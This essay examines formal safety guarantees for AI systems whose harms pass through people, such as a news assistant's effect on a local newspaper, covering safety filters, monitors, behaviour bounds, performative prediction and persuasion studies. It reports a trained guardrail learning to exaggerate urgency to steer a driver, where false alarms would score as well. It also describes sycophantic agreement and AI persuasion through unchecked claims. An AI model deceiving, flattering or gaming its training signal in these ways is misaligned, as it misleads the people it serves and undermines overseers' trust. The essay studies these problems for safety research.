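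The guarantee now compares the real town with a simulated one. In the example, assuming a yearly decline of 10% when the true figure is 5% makes a loss of 1,310 subscribers look like a gain of 560, and nobody can observe the town without the assistant to check. U must also mean the same thing in both towns. This condition fails if the system changes what people value, a problem covered in the section on influence. If the baseline model is inside the AI system, outsiders may not be able to inspect it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) proves that they can still use the system's behaviour to bound the harm that such a model assigns to a decision.

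Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, point out that even a randomised trial never reveals both outcomes for the same patient. In a perfect trial of the two treatments above, 50% of patients would die without treatment and 20% with either treatment. Those figures are compatible with any harm between 0 and 0.2, so the trial could not show which treatment kills people who would have lived without it.

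Sawant and Stensrud's main objection is that pairwise comparisons can run in a circle. They imagine three ways of dealing with latent tuberculosis, with outcomes ranked from 1 (death) to 6 (cure without side effects):

| Treatment | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| None | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five sixths, 6 for the rest |

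At least half of the patients do better on strong antibiotics than on none, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two thirds do worse on weak antibiotics than on none. A filter that compared each treatment only with the previous one could approve both switches and end with weak antibiotics, which it would have rejected at the outset. The baseline, a simulated town without the assistant, therefore has to stay fixed, even though it becomes less plausible every year.

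Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average utilities, which a trial can measure and which never produce a cyclic ranking. If the ranks are used as utilities, all three treatments average 3.5 and none is harmful. But in an average, one patient's gain can offset another's death. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead measures the share of people in a given situation whom an action leaves worse off, and notes that this share can be large even when the action is better on average. A guarantee about averages is easier to check, but it does not protect any particular person.

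### Unequal treatment

Suppose a lender's system should give an applicant the same answer whatever her surname. She applies once, under one surname, and the system refuses her. Either a refusal or an acceptance can be proper on its own. The wrong lies in the difference between the answer she received and the one she would have received under another surname, in an application that never took place.

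*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines the concept needed here. An ordinary property is a set of permitted histories, so one can check each history by itself. A *hyperproperty* is a set of permitted sets of histories, so one has to check the whole set of histories that a system can produce. In the paper's simplest example, requiring the mean response time in each run to be under one second is an ordinary property. Requiring the mean over all runs to be under one second is a hyperproperty, because whether one slow run is acceptable depends on all the others.

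For some hyperproperties, a small number of histories is enough to prove a violation. The lender's rule needs two, in which the same application gets different answers under different surnames. Clarkson and Schneider call this *2-safety*, or k-safety in general, and prove that it always reduces to an ordinary safety property if k copies of the system run side by side. The state becomes the pair (x₁, x₂), and F contains the pairs in which the surname alone has changed the answer. This doubles the number of variables, so even a five-variable model becomes too large for grid-based reachability. An auditor can test software by submitting the same application twice, but no one can rerun a town's history, so the second history has to come from a model.

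Even this repair fails for a limit on the mean response time over all runs. Any finite collection of slow runs could belong to a system whose other runs are fast enough to bring the mean under the limit, so no finite amount of observation can prove a violation. Clarkson and Schneider note that a cap on the longest response time would be a safety property. Such a cap would also forbid the occasional slow response that a limit on the mean allows.

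Safety filters work by removing some of a system's possible behaviours, which can never break an ordinary property but can break a hyperproperty. In Clarkson and Schneider's example, a program outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, chosen arbitrarily, so its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. Restricting the program to the third option adds no new behaviour, but the program then reveals the secret every time. A housing lottery could become unfair in the same way if a filter blocked some of the draws for an unrelated reason. Removing behaviours cannot break hyperproperties of the k-safety kind. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys methods for checking and monitoring hyperproperties and for building systems that satisfy them.

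Adding population statistics to the state solves the problem when everyone in the comparison appears in the same history and the system records them. Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Shields*, do this for classifiers that accept or reject people from two groups, A and B. Four counters record how many people from each group have applied and how many the system has accepted. The requirement is that the acceptance rates differ by at most κ:

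| accepted A / applied A − accepted B / applied B | ≤ κ

The shield changes decisions where necessary so that the requirement holds after a fixed number of decisions. In tests on standard datasets with 100 decisions per run, classifiers without a shield violated the requirement in 44% of cases, and those with one never did.

Restarting such a shield each period can still produce an unfair total. Suppose one person from A and 49 from B apply in the first period, and the system rejects them all. In the second period, 49 from A and one from B apply, and it accepts them all. The acceptance rates are equal within each period, but over both periods the system has accepted 49 of 50 from A and one of 50 from B. A shield that carries its counters forward avoids this, but after some histories no continuation within the next period is fair, so recursive feasibility is a difficulty even with four counters.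 Cano and colleagues guarantee fairness under an assumption that excludes such histories, and their shield stops intervening when the assumption fails.

Fairness can also be a liveness property. In *Energy Shields for Fairness*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) consider two companies that bid equally for advertising space, so each should get half, within ten percentage points. If company A has had 40 of the first 100 adverts and the next would go to B, A's share would fall to 40/101, so a simple shield gives the slot to A instead. This keeps A's share from falling below 40%, but the share could stay near 40% forever. The paper's energy shield intervenes at random, more often as the imbalance grows, and steers the share towards one half in the long run, but it guarantees the short-run limits only with high probability.

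With a population state, the guarantee applies to totals. It covers the people the system counted, over the period it counted them, and it permits a wrong to one member of a group if the group's rate stays within bounds. The method can extend beyond a single lender or employer. If one assistant serves 500 towns, the number of towns without a newspaper is an ordinary state variable, because the 500 histories are parts of one larger history. Such a total also includes contributions that are negligible individually, as discussed in the section on resources.

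### Where erosion begins, and who decides

According to Alpern and Schneider, the "bad thing" that a safety property forbids must be discrete, with an identifiable point at which it happens. Unlike the closure of a newspaper, the loss of effective scrutiny of a council has no such point. Suppose a reporter who used to attend 48 council meetings a year attends one fewer each year. No single missed meeting begins the erosion, although it is plainly far advanced by the time the reporter attends three. The number of meetings attended is a valid state variable, but it has no value at which scrutiny stops being effective.

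The best fix is a conservative threshold. If residents place the limit anywhere between 12 and 30 meetings, the designer can let F contain all states with fewer than 30. A system that stays out of F then also stays out of every resident's failure set. The choice of 30 is still slightly arbitrary, but that matters less than it would for a threshold in the middle of the disputed range.

With this repair, the guarantee concerns a number of meetings that everyone considers sufficient, but it does not determine when erosion begins. It will restrict the system at 29 meetings even if most residents see nothing wrong. A larger F also shrinks the maximal safe set M, sometimes until it is empty. If the reporter attends only 26 meetings today, the town is already in F, so no safe plan exists.

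Adopting the strictest limit works only if everyone measures failure on the same scale. A newspaper's owner may define failure as cash reserves below six months' costs, and its readers may define it as a subscription price above £10 a month. It may be possible to meet either limit but not both, which would leave no safe state.

Disputes of this kind are partly about whose standard applies. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that steers into a fence, injuring its driver, because it would otherwise have hit a stationary car and hurt him more. The manufacturer compares the swerve with doing nothing. The driver compares it with being alerted, which he says would have let him avoid both collisions. Under their definition, the swerve does strict harm given the driver's list of options but not given the manufacturer's. They consider this a strength because it shows exactly where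 the two sides disagree, but they do not claim that it settles who is right.

It matters who has the authority to define the failure set F, because safety is easier to prove when F is smaller. If F is empty, every state is safe forever and the proof is trivial. An operator that defines F for its own system has a reason to leave out contested harms, and the resulting proof can be correct without giving the people affected any reason to rely on it.

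A public body that answers to those people has a better claim to set the threshold, but it may be an interested party too. In the newspaper's case, the obvious candidate is the council, which the reporter was there to scrutinise. A body that answers to the public must also be free to change its mind, whereas the proof of recursive feasibility assumes that F stays the same. If the council sets the threshold at 12 meetings and later raises it to 30, a town with 20 meetings immediately goes from safe to failed. A threshold of 30 from the beginning would have avoided this, but it would have restricted the system throughout the years in which the council was content with 12.

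## Harms that pass through other people's choices

The farmers in the lake model could cut the phosphorus load themselves, though slowly. An assistant that answers questions about local news can affect the newspaper only through readers, who decide whether to keep their subscriptions. If its answers lead enough readers to cancel that the paper closes, the closure is a *socially mediated harm*, a harm that a system's action causes only through other people's later choices. To prove anything about such a harm, the designer has to include those people in the model.

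### A game against a virtual adversary

In *Human-AI Safety*, Andrea Bajcsy and Jaime Fisac call an interaction safe if it meets the person's critical needs at all times. One of their examples is a child who asks a chatbot for help preparing food. If the chatbot only says to take a bowl, the child may later put a metal one in the microwave, so a safe answer specifies a microwave-safe bowl from the start.

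Their model has three states:

- The *world state* s covers the facts outside both parties, such as what the bowl is made of.
- The *human internal state* h covers the person's beliefs and intentions.
- The *AI internal state* q is the system's own representation of the situation. For a chatbot, it can be a numerical encoding of the conversation so far.

Let u be the AI's action, d the person's action, and o₁ and o₂ what the person and the AI observe. The states then evolve as

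s(t+1) = f₁(s, u, d)

h(t+1) = f₂(h, u, d, o₁)

q(t+1) = f₃(q, u, d, o₂)

The AI has direct access only to q, so the safety calculation must use q. This leads to two failure sets. The *true failure set* F\* contains the pairs (s, h) that violate a critical need, for instance through injury, financial ruin or psychological harm. The *inferred failure set* F̂ contains the internal states q in which the AI judges that such a violation may have occurred. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest four sources for F̂: rules that designers and society set for everyone, common sense a language model has absorbed from its training data, explicit feedback such as a user's mention of an allergy, and needs the AI infers from a person's behaviour.

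The behaviour bound D(q) depends here on what the AI knows. The designer can include everything a person could possibly do, or leave out some conduct, such as knowingly doing something harmful. The maximal safe set is then

M = { q(0) : some AI policy keeps q(t) outside F̂ for all t ≥ 0, whatever the person does within D(q) }

To compute M, Bajcsy and Fisac set up a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The AI tries to keep a margin ℓ(q), which is negative inside F̂, as high as possible. A virtual adversary picks the human action that lowers it most. The value of the game satisfies

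V(q) = max over u, min over d in D(q), of min{ ℓ(q), average over o₂ of V(q′) }

where q′ is the next internal state, and M contains the states with V(q) ≥ 0. The calculation doesn't assume that the child wants to get hurt. The adversary is a way of covering every response within the bound without estimating how likely each one is.

Averaging over observations is hard to reconcile with a guarantee that allows no exceptions. If an action has a 90% chance of leading to a value of +1 and a 10% chance of leading to −1, the average is +0.8 and the action passes. To rule out failure, the designer would have to use the worst observation as well as the worst human action.

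Bajcsy and Fisac then build a safety filter from a fallback policy and a *monitor*, which checks proposed actions. Their theorem is that if the monitor approves the initial state, the filtered system stays outside F̂ for all time, whatever the AI's ordinary policy proposes and whatever the person does within D(q). The paper doesn't include a proof, but the reasoning resembles the argument for recursive feasibility, with the fallback policy in place of the shifted plan. Any fallback policy works if the monitor predicts its results accurately, but a poor one makes the filter intervene more often.

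### What the theorem covers

The theorem keeps the system out of F̂, which protects people from F\* only if q lies in F̂ whenever the real situation lies in F\*. An AI could meet this condition by tracking every situation compatible with its observations and treating q as a failure if any of them is a failure, provided the true situation is always among those it tracks. But a chatbot can seldom rule out that a user is in distress, so q might lie in F̂ from the first message, in which case M would be empty.

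If the AI relies on a single best guess instead, it can satisfy the theorem by failing to detect the harm. An assistant that never receives the newspaper's subscriber figures may estimate that the paper is doing well until the day it closes. The theorem still holds, because the assistant's internal state never enters F̂. Bajcsy and Fisac mention a chatbot that makes a racist remark and doesn't detect the effect on the user. They expect learned systems to offer only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, which leaves room for rare catastrophes.

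As with any behaviour bound, the theorem also lapses once a person acts outside D(q).

### A first implementation

A team that includes both Bajcsy and Fisac has since trained filters of this kind for language models. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, tested them in three simulated settings:

- *Driving.* A language model reads a description of the road and chooses every half second whether to steer left, right or straight on. It fails if the car hits one of two obstacles or leaves the road.
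- *Shopping.* The model has to bring a shopping cart under a $50 budget and can remove at most five items before checkout.
- *Advising a driver.* The model writes a sentence of advice to a second language model that plays a human driver. One version of this driver has no special instructions. The other heeds only advice that sounds urgent, and otherwise picks a different action from the one recommended.

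The guardrail was a small language model with about a billion parameters. Pandya and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning with the discounted safety equation described earlier, using a discount factor of 0.99. The training signal came from outcomes in the simulator, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the money left in the budget. Training took 66 to 150 hours on one graphics card, depending on the setting.

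| Setting | Comparison | Success without the guardrail | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 77.3% |
| Shopping | The same small model, untrained | 62.5% | 87.5% |
| Advice at every step, ordinary driver | The same small model, untrained | 82.4% | 84.9% |
| Advice at every step, driver who heeds only urgency | The same small model, untrained | 42.9% | 53.3% |
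| Advice only when needed, ordinary driver | Driver alone | 44.9% | 64.2% |
| Advice only when needed, driver who heeds only urgency | Driver alone | 26.4% | 41.6% |

Using text alone, the guardrail came fairly close to a driving filter with access to the car's exact position, which succeeded in 85.2% of runs. Another baseline combined a recovery policy with a monitor that checked only whether the next action would cause a crash. This hardly improved the success rate, because the monitor reacted too late for the recovery policy to help. The shopping result is based on only eight starting carts. The guardrail handled seven, as did GPT-4o without any special training, and the untrained model handled five. The comparison models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones might do better. In the advice tests, the prompt gave the guardrail the correct steering action, so it only had to persuade the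 driver.

The guardrail's weak point was its monitor, which recognised only 56% of the cases in the driving test where the fallback would have failed after a proposed action. The theorem assumes an accurate monitor, and Pandya and colleagues claim no formal guarantee. Their equations also don't represent people as an adversary. The simulated driver is a fixed part of the environment, so the results apply to that driver and not to every driver whose behaviour stays within some bound.

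The harms in these tests also happen much faster than the loss of a newspaper. In the paper's sample prompt, the goal is 90 m away and the car travels at 10 m/s, so the drive takes about nine seconds, or 18 decisions. Discounting barely reduces the weight of a harm over so few steps, but it would make the newspaper's closure count for almost nothing. Only the advice tests involve a socially mediated harm, which passes through a single simulated person who decides within half a second.

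### How much people may push

A simple example shows how strongly the guarantee depends on the behaviour bound. Let r be the share of residents who get their local news only from the assistant, and suppose that the newspaper can't survive if r exceeds 0.9. Each month, the assistant can lower r by at most 0.03 by recommending the paper to readers. Residents can raise it by up to w by dropping the paper or telling friends about the assistant. Then

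r(t+1) = r(t) − u(t) + d(t), with 0 ≤ u ≤ 0.03 and 0 ≤ d ≤ w

With w = 0.02, the assistant can always outweigh the residents. Its full effort lowers r by 0.01 even in the worst month, so every state up to the limit of 0.9 is safe. With w = 0.05, r can rise by 0.02 a month despite full effort. At that rate, it reaches the limit from 0.5 in 20 months and passes it in the next. Even from zero, it reaches the limit in 45 months, so no state is safe.

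At w = 0.03, M goes from containing every acceptable state to containing none. For the braking car, a small error in the braking rate moved the boundary of M by a few metres. Here, a designer who estimates w at 0.02 when it is really 0.04 certifies every acceptable state, although none is safe. The error would also be easy to miss, because residents may push at less than their maximum for years.

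Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, measured what happens when a behaviour bound fails. In this simulation, a car meets a person crossing a highway, who may be on foot or on a Segway. The filter watches the person's movements and narrows the bound as it becomes more confident about who they are and where they are going. In theory, an exact filter is safe as long as the bound always contains what the person actually does. Hu ran 20,000 trials with a learned filter against an opponent trained to cause crashes:

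| Did the bound always contain the person's actions? | Trials | Unsafe trials |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 19,525 | 100 (0.5%) |
| No | 475 | 338 (71%) |

Hu then used a classifier to predict where the bound would be reliable, and started trials only from those situations. Unsafe trials fell from 438 to 107, but the bound was still wrong in 101 of those, so nearly all the remaining risk came from misjudging the person. This happened even though each trial lasted ten seconds and the maximum speeds of pedestrians and Segways are well known.

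### Four ways to model people

The most cautious approach treats people as an adversary who can do anything physically possible. This assumption is often workable for robots because human limbs have limited strength and speed. In the reliance example, however, nothing physical prevents every resident from dropping the newspaper in the same month. No state would be safe under this assumption, and the designer would learn only that the residents could all drop the newspaper.

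Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy (2024), in *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games*, show what a robot gains by relaxing this assumption. In their simulation, a robot arm and a human arm reach for objects on the same table, and neither knows which object the other wants. The robot collided in 28.5% of trials without any safety method. The three methods below differ in how they model the person:

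| Model of the person | Collisions | Average time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | 1.4% | 2.6 s |
| Predicted without regard to the robot's plan | 1.5% | 2.5 s |
| Predicted, with the response to the robot's plan included | 1.9% | 1.9 s |

The third robot was faster because its plans relied on the person moving out of the way. When the simulated person always reached for the robot's apparent target, the robot's collision rate doubled to 3.8%. A person who never changed their mind caused no such increase, because the predicted set of actions was wide enough to include that behaviour.

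Modelling people's choices as a bounded disturbance, as in the reliance example with w = 0.02, is a middle option between treating people as an adversary and predicting what they will do. It keeps the worst-case reasoning but limits how bad the worst case can be. Past behaviour is usually the only source for that limit. The largest monthly rise in the last five years is easy to look up, but unlike a motor's maximum torque, it doesn't limit how large the next rise can be.

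If the designer instead treats people as a random process, extreme behaviour is possible but rare. Suppose that residents push by 0.05 in 30% of months (the bad months) and by 0.01 in the others. The average push is 0.022, less than the assistant's 0.03. At full effort, r rises by 0.02 in a bad month and falls by 0.02 in a good one. Starting from 0.8, r passes the limit if bad months ever outnumber good ones by six, which has a probability of (3/7)⁶, or about 0.6%. This risk may be acceptable once, but it recurs each time r returns to 0.8. After 100 returns, the chance of at least one failure is about 46%. A random model can therefore support a guarantee only for a limited period. The calculation assumes that months are independent. If residents copy one another, bad months cluster and the risk is higher.

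People can also be strategic, choosing their behaviour with the system's rules in mind. Suppose the ordinary push is 0.02, and a company earning money from the assistant can add another 0.02 in any six months of each calendar year. At full effort, r then rises by 0.01 in the months the company chooses and falls by 0.01 in the others. If the company chooses alternate months, r never rises more than 0.01 above its starting point. But the company can also choose the last six months of one year and the first six of the next, which takes r from 0.8 to 0.92. The yearly total is the same in both cases, so a model fitted to yearly totals would not distinguish them.

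Hu's opponent also learned to act strategically, moving in ways that kept the car's estimate of whether it was a pedestrian or a Segway rider close to even. As a result, the car took longer to recognize what the opponent might do next. A system facing people who act this way needs a bound that covers attempts to mislead it. Evidence about how people behave when they have no reason to mislead the system is of little use for setting that bound.

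### When deployment changes behaviour

All four models have to come from data, which the designer usually collects before the system is in use. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas described the problem with this in economic policy, now called the Lucas critique. Economists had estimated how inflation, employment and spending moved together in the past, and used the results to predict the effects of new policies. But these relationships depended on what people expected the government to do, so a new policy could change the relationships economists had used to predict its effects.

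Machine learning has a version of the same problem. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome that it predicts. Let P(θ) be the distribution of data that results when model θ is in use, and let loss(Z; θ) be the model's error on a data point Z. The *performative risk* is

Risk(θ) = average of loss(Z; θ) over Z drawn from P(θ)

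The model appears twice, once as the predictor and once as a cause of the data. The common response is to keep retraining. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) writes this as a rule in which the next model is the one with the lowest average loss on data that the present model produced:

θ(i+1) = the θ that minimises the average of loss(Z; θ) over Z drawn from P(θ(i))

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining returns the same model, which means its predictions fit the world that results from using it. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk of any model, including stable ones.

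A stable model can still describe an unsafe world. Suppose that the designer of the news assistant measures the residents' push before deployment and finds w = 0.02. The filter uses an assumed bound ŵ, and the larger ŵ is, the earlier it starts to recommend the newspaper. Some residents dislike this and look for ways around it, so the true bound becomes

w = 0.02 + 0.5ŵ

The designer deploys the filter with ŵ = 0.02, and the true bound rises to 0.03. Retraining with ŵ = 0.03 raises the bound to 0.035, and retraining with ŵ = 0.035 raises it to 0.0375. With further retraining the bound approaches 0.04, and until it gets there, each estimate is correct for the previous period but too low for the next. The process is stable at 0.04, where the estimate equals the true bound. But the assistant can lower r by only 0.03 a month, so no state is safe at that bound.

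The proof needs a bound that still holds after people react to the filter that uses it. In the example, ŵ must satisfy 0.02 + 0.5ŵ ≤ ŵ, so it must be at least 0.04. If every increase in ŵ raised w by more than that increase, no finite bound would work.

Most of the theory concerns whether retraining converges. Perdomo and colleagues give conditions under which it reaches a stable point, and a later review, *Performative Prediction* (2023), notes that the extensions of this result all rely on regularity assumptions about how the data shift. Hardt's *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) proves that suitably regularised retraining converges even when the model's influence is arbitrarily strong, provided the data contain what the paper calls a nonzero stable signal. These results are reassuring for someone who wants accurate predictions, but a safety proof needs a bound that holds from the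 first day, and eventual convergence doesn't provide one.

Performative prediction also describes people differently from the strategic model. According to *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), it assumes that people's responses change smoothly with the deployed model, while other work derives those responses from what people want. Smoothness is easier to estimate from data, but the assumption can fail. In the earlier example, a tiny change in the filter's threshold could lead the company to move its whole campaign to another month.

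Hu's verification of the car's filter relies on an assumption of this kind, that the car's and the person's actions don't change the distribution of interactions from which the test trials are drawn. Hu acknowledges that this may fail when the filter's actions substantially influence the other person, and points to newer statistical methods for such cases. Such influence is normal for a system that talks to people all day. The section on recursive feasibility discusses how to keep a behaviour bound valid over years.

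### Whether free choices end the system's responsibility

Some people would reject this whole analysis on the grounds that the assistant didn't close the newspaper. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that a free, deliberate and informed act by another person usually breaks the chain of causation. If a shopkeeper sells matches to a customer who then decides to burn down a house with them, the customer caused the fire, not the shopkeeper. By the same reasoning, the readers caused the newspaper to close by cancelling their subscriptions.

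But the principle covers too few cases to support the objection. Hart and Honoré had in mind people who know what they are doing and mean to exploit the situation. A reader who cancels to save £10 a month doesn't intend to end reporting on the council, and probably doesn't know how close the paper is to closing. Hart and Honoré also accepted that someone can be responsible for inducing another person to act, or for providing an opportunity for harm, as when a caretaker leaves a door unlocked and a thief gets in. An assistant that advises readers to cancel would be inducing them to act.

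Responsibility is also separate from prevention. A pharmacist checks for dangerous drug combinations even though the patient decides whether to take the pills. A failure set lists outcomes the designer wants to avoid, so the designer can include the newspaper's closure without blaming the assistant.

The objection does have force when people choose the outcome knowingly. If the residents understand that the paper will close and still prefer the assistant, a system that tries to keep the paper open overrides their choice. Bajcsy and Fisac's behaviour bound allows for this because the designer can exclude harmful actions that a person takes knowing the consequences. The guarantee would then cover mistakes but not informed choices, much like Hart and Honoré's principle.

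However, this solution gives the assistant an easy way to avoid the bound. Whether a reader counts as informed depends on q, which the assistant can change by issuing a warning. A line of small print under every answer, saying that local newspapers need subscribers, might be enough to move all cancellations outside the bound. The guarantee would remain formally valid while covering almost nothing. To prevent this, the designer needs a test of whether readers have understood the warning, but their understanding is part of h, which the assistant can't observe.

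### Whether the filter has to steer people

A filter that models how people respond can also use the model to influence them. Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge that others could misuse their methods to build manipulative systems. They argue that a safety filter considers all plausible responses without ranking them by likelihood, and that this makes its predictions harder to exploit for manipulation.

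How far this reply works depends on whether the AI's actions can change the behaviour bound. If the bound is fixed, the AI cannot shrink the set of responses it must prepare for, so it gains nothing by making people more predictable. If the bound depends on the AI's actions, the AI can enlarge the safe set by influencing people. In the experiment with the two arms, the range of human actions that the robot had to consider was about a third smaller when the prediction took the robot's plan into account. Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy describe a trial in which the robot reached for a bottle so that the person would switch to a mug, and they present this as an advantage of the method. In Bajcsy and Fisac's model, the bound D(q) depends on the AI's internal state, which depends partly on the AI's actions, so their reply only partly succeeds.

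A more serious concern is that training in the advice tests did not measure whether the guardrail told the truth. The guardrail was prompted to convince the driver and rewarded for keeping the car on the road and away from obstacles. With the driver who heeds only urgency, it learned to stress the danger and write the recommended action in capital letters. In the example that Pandya and colleagues show, there was an obstacle ahead, but a false alarm that kept the car on the road would have scored just as well.

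Sometimes an AI system can prevent harm only by influencing people. The news assistant can lower r only by persuading residents to read the paper, so a ban on all influence would leave it with u = 0 and no safe state for any w above zero. A more reasonable rule would allow honest recommendations and forbid deception and pressure. The next section covers whether a designer can make that distinction and how strongly AI systems already change people's views.

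Such a rule must be in the model from the start because it limits the actions in U. Suppose that honest recommendations can lower r by only 0.015 a month, and the other 0.015 came from exaggerating the paper's merits. With w = 0.02, r can then rise by 0.005 a month even with the strongest honest recommendations, and a town that starts at 0.5 can reach the limit of 0.9 in 80 months. A designer who computed M with the full 0.03 and added the rule afterwards would wrongly believe that every state up to 0.9 was safe.

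## Influence on beliefs and preferences

A rule that permits honest recommendations and forbids deception and pressure restricts the assistant's actions but not their effects on the people who listen. An assistant could tell a resident only the truth and still, over several years, leave her unable to form her own opinions about local politics. To rule this out, the designer has to add a variable describing the resident to the state and decide which values of that variable count as failure.

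### Three candidate variables

The simplest candidate is the distance that a belief has moved. Let b be a resident's agreement with some claim, from 0 to 100, and let b₀ be her agreement before she first used the assistant. With a tolerance of 30 points,

F = { (b, b₀) : |b − b₀| > 30 }

The set F wrongly includes some results of good teaching. Suppose a resident is sure that the council spends nothing on flood defences. The assistant shows her the accounts, and her agreement with the claim falls from 90 to 5. This change puts her well inside F, even though she has learned something true.

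The set also misses a resident who is already convinced that her neighbours are spying on her, because her belief doesn't change when the assistant tells her every day that she is right. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in real conversations with the AI assistant Claude. In conversations that risked distorting someone's picture of reality, the most common mechanism was flattering agreement with what the person already believed.

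A baseline model, the simulated copy of the town without the assistant, would flag the second case if the resident would otherwise have changed her mind. It would still flag the lesson about flood defences. Measuring how far beliefs are from the truth would avoid flagging the lesson, but this works only for questions of fact, not for questions such as whether the council should spend more on flood defences or on schools.

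Another candidate is dependence on the system, measured by the share of decisions a person brings to the assistant, for example, or by how badly she copes without it. This measure would wrongly flag a beginning programmer who asks a good tutor about every line for the first two months, and it would miss a man who cuts off his brother because of one conversation with the assistant and never opens it again. Sharma and colleagues deliberately separate deference and loss of skill from harm. Someone who relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars still sees the world accurately and acts on her own values. A later section discusses what happens if the GPS fails.

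The last candidate is the capacity to consider alternatives. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, ask whether a long exchange with an assistant encourages reflection or gradually makes alternatives harder to consider. Counting the options a person takes seriously is an imperfect measure of this capacity, because the count can also fall when someone learns. A trainee doctor may start with ten possible explanations for a rash and, after excellent teaching, consider only two. The measure also misses harms that leave the capacity intact. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, someone who cares about a forest is short of time and asks an AI to write her public comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment misstates her position, her action does not express her values, even though she could have written an accurate comment herself.

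Capacity still seems the best of the three variables. A good teacher usually leaves the student able to explain the view she has given up, so the trainee doctor and the resident who read the accounts would pass a test that measured whether people can give reasons instead of how many options they still consider. Measuring capacity also doesn't require the designer to decide what people ought to believe. However, there is no agreed scale for it, and most of the available evidence concerns the other two variables.

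### How far one conversation moves people

Persuasion experiments usually measure how far people's stated opinions move. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Their partner was either an AI system prompted to persuade them or a human with a financial incentive to do so, and they were not told which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

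The AI systems moved people by about 13 points relative to the control group, compared with 4.7 for members of the public, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 8.3 for elite competitive debaters. After hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, the debaters reached 9.7. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

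The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it said. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants could hardly tell when a partner's claims were false.

If the association is causal, an assistant restricted to true claims would lose little persuasive power, as long as it had enough of them. This would help an assistant that has to persuade residents to read the newspaper, but it would also mean that the rule about honest recommendations puts no useful limit on how far beliefs can move.

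Hackenburg and colleagues measured single exchanges, but they contacted participants again in September 2026, mostly ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months.

Whether the shift stays within a tolerance of 30 points depends on what happens when people talk to the system again. If the shift is a running total that decays at a constant rate, a fall from 12.9 to 1.9 points in ten months means a loss of about 17% a month. If a resident has one such conversation every month and each adds another 12.9 points, her total passes 30 at the third conversation and levels off at about 74. If each conversation instead adds half as much as the one before, the total can never exceed 25.8. Both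 assumptions fit the follow-up, but she enters F only under the first. Hackenburg and colleagues leave the effect of repeated conversations to future research.

### Weeks of use

Trials that last for weeks come closer to measuring how people change over time. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,364 Americans for three weeks and randomly assigned them to a sycophantic AI that affirmed their views, a neutral one that offered several perspectives, a challenging one that argued back, or no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day.

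The results look different for each candidate variable:

| Variable | Closest measure in the trial | Sycophantic compared with neutral AI |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of beliefs | Certainty about one's own perspective | No significant difference |
| Dependence | Preference for close friends and family over the AI as a source of advice | Smaller by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale |
| Capacity to consider alternatives | Intellectual humility | No significant difference |

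These matches are loose, because certainty differs from distance moved and humility is only part of the ability to weigh alternatives. Still, a failure set defined on dependence would capture a change that the other two would miss.

Participants with the sycophantic AI were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 out of 7, against 5.70), though they spent no less time with other people. Both differences are small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation. The shift in advice-seeking appeared early and then persisted, so it seems to be a one-time change rather than a cumulative one. Only the feeling of being understood by the AI kept growing, even though the AI remembered nothing between conversations.

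In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. So users can't be relied on to avoid the style that affected advice-seeking and social satisfaction.

A four-week trial by Fang and colleagues (2025) is a useful check on these results. It randomly assigned people to different ways of using a chatbot and different kinds of conversation. Li and colleagues report that the updated analysis found no significant effect of the assigned conditions on any measured outcome. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they may have turned to it because they were already doing badly.

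Both trials were much shorter than the eight years the newspaper takes to close. Together they suggest that a few weeks of use has either small effects or no detectable ones, but the size of slower effects remains unknown.

### Disempowerment in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues studied far more people but did not follow them over time. They analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers are from Anthropic, which develops Claude. The team defines a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less their own, or their actions less faithful to their values.

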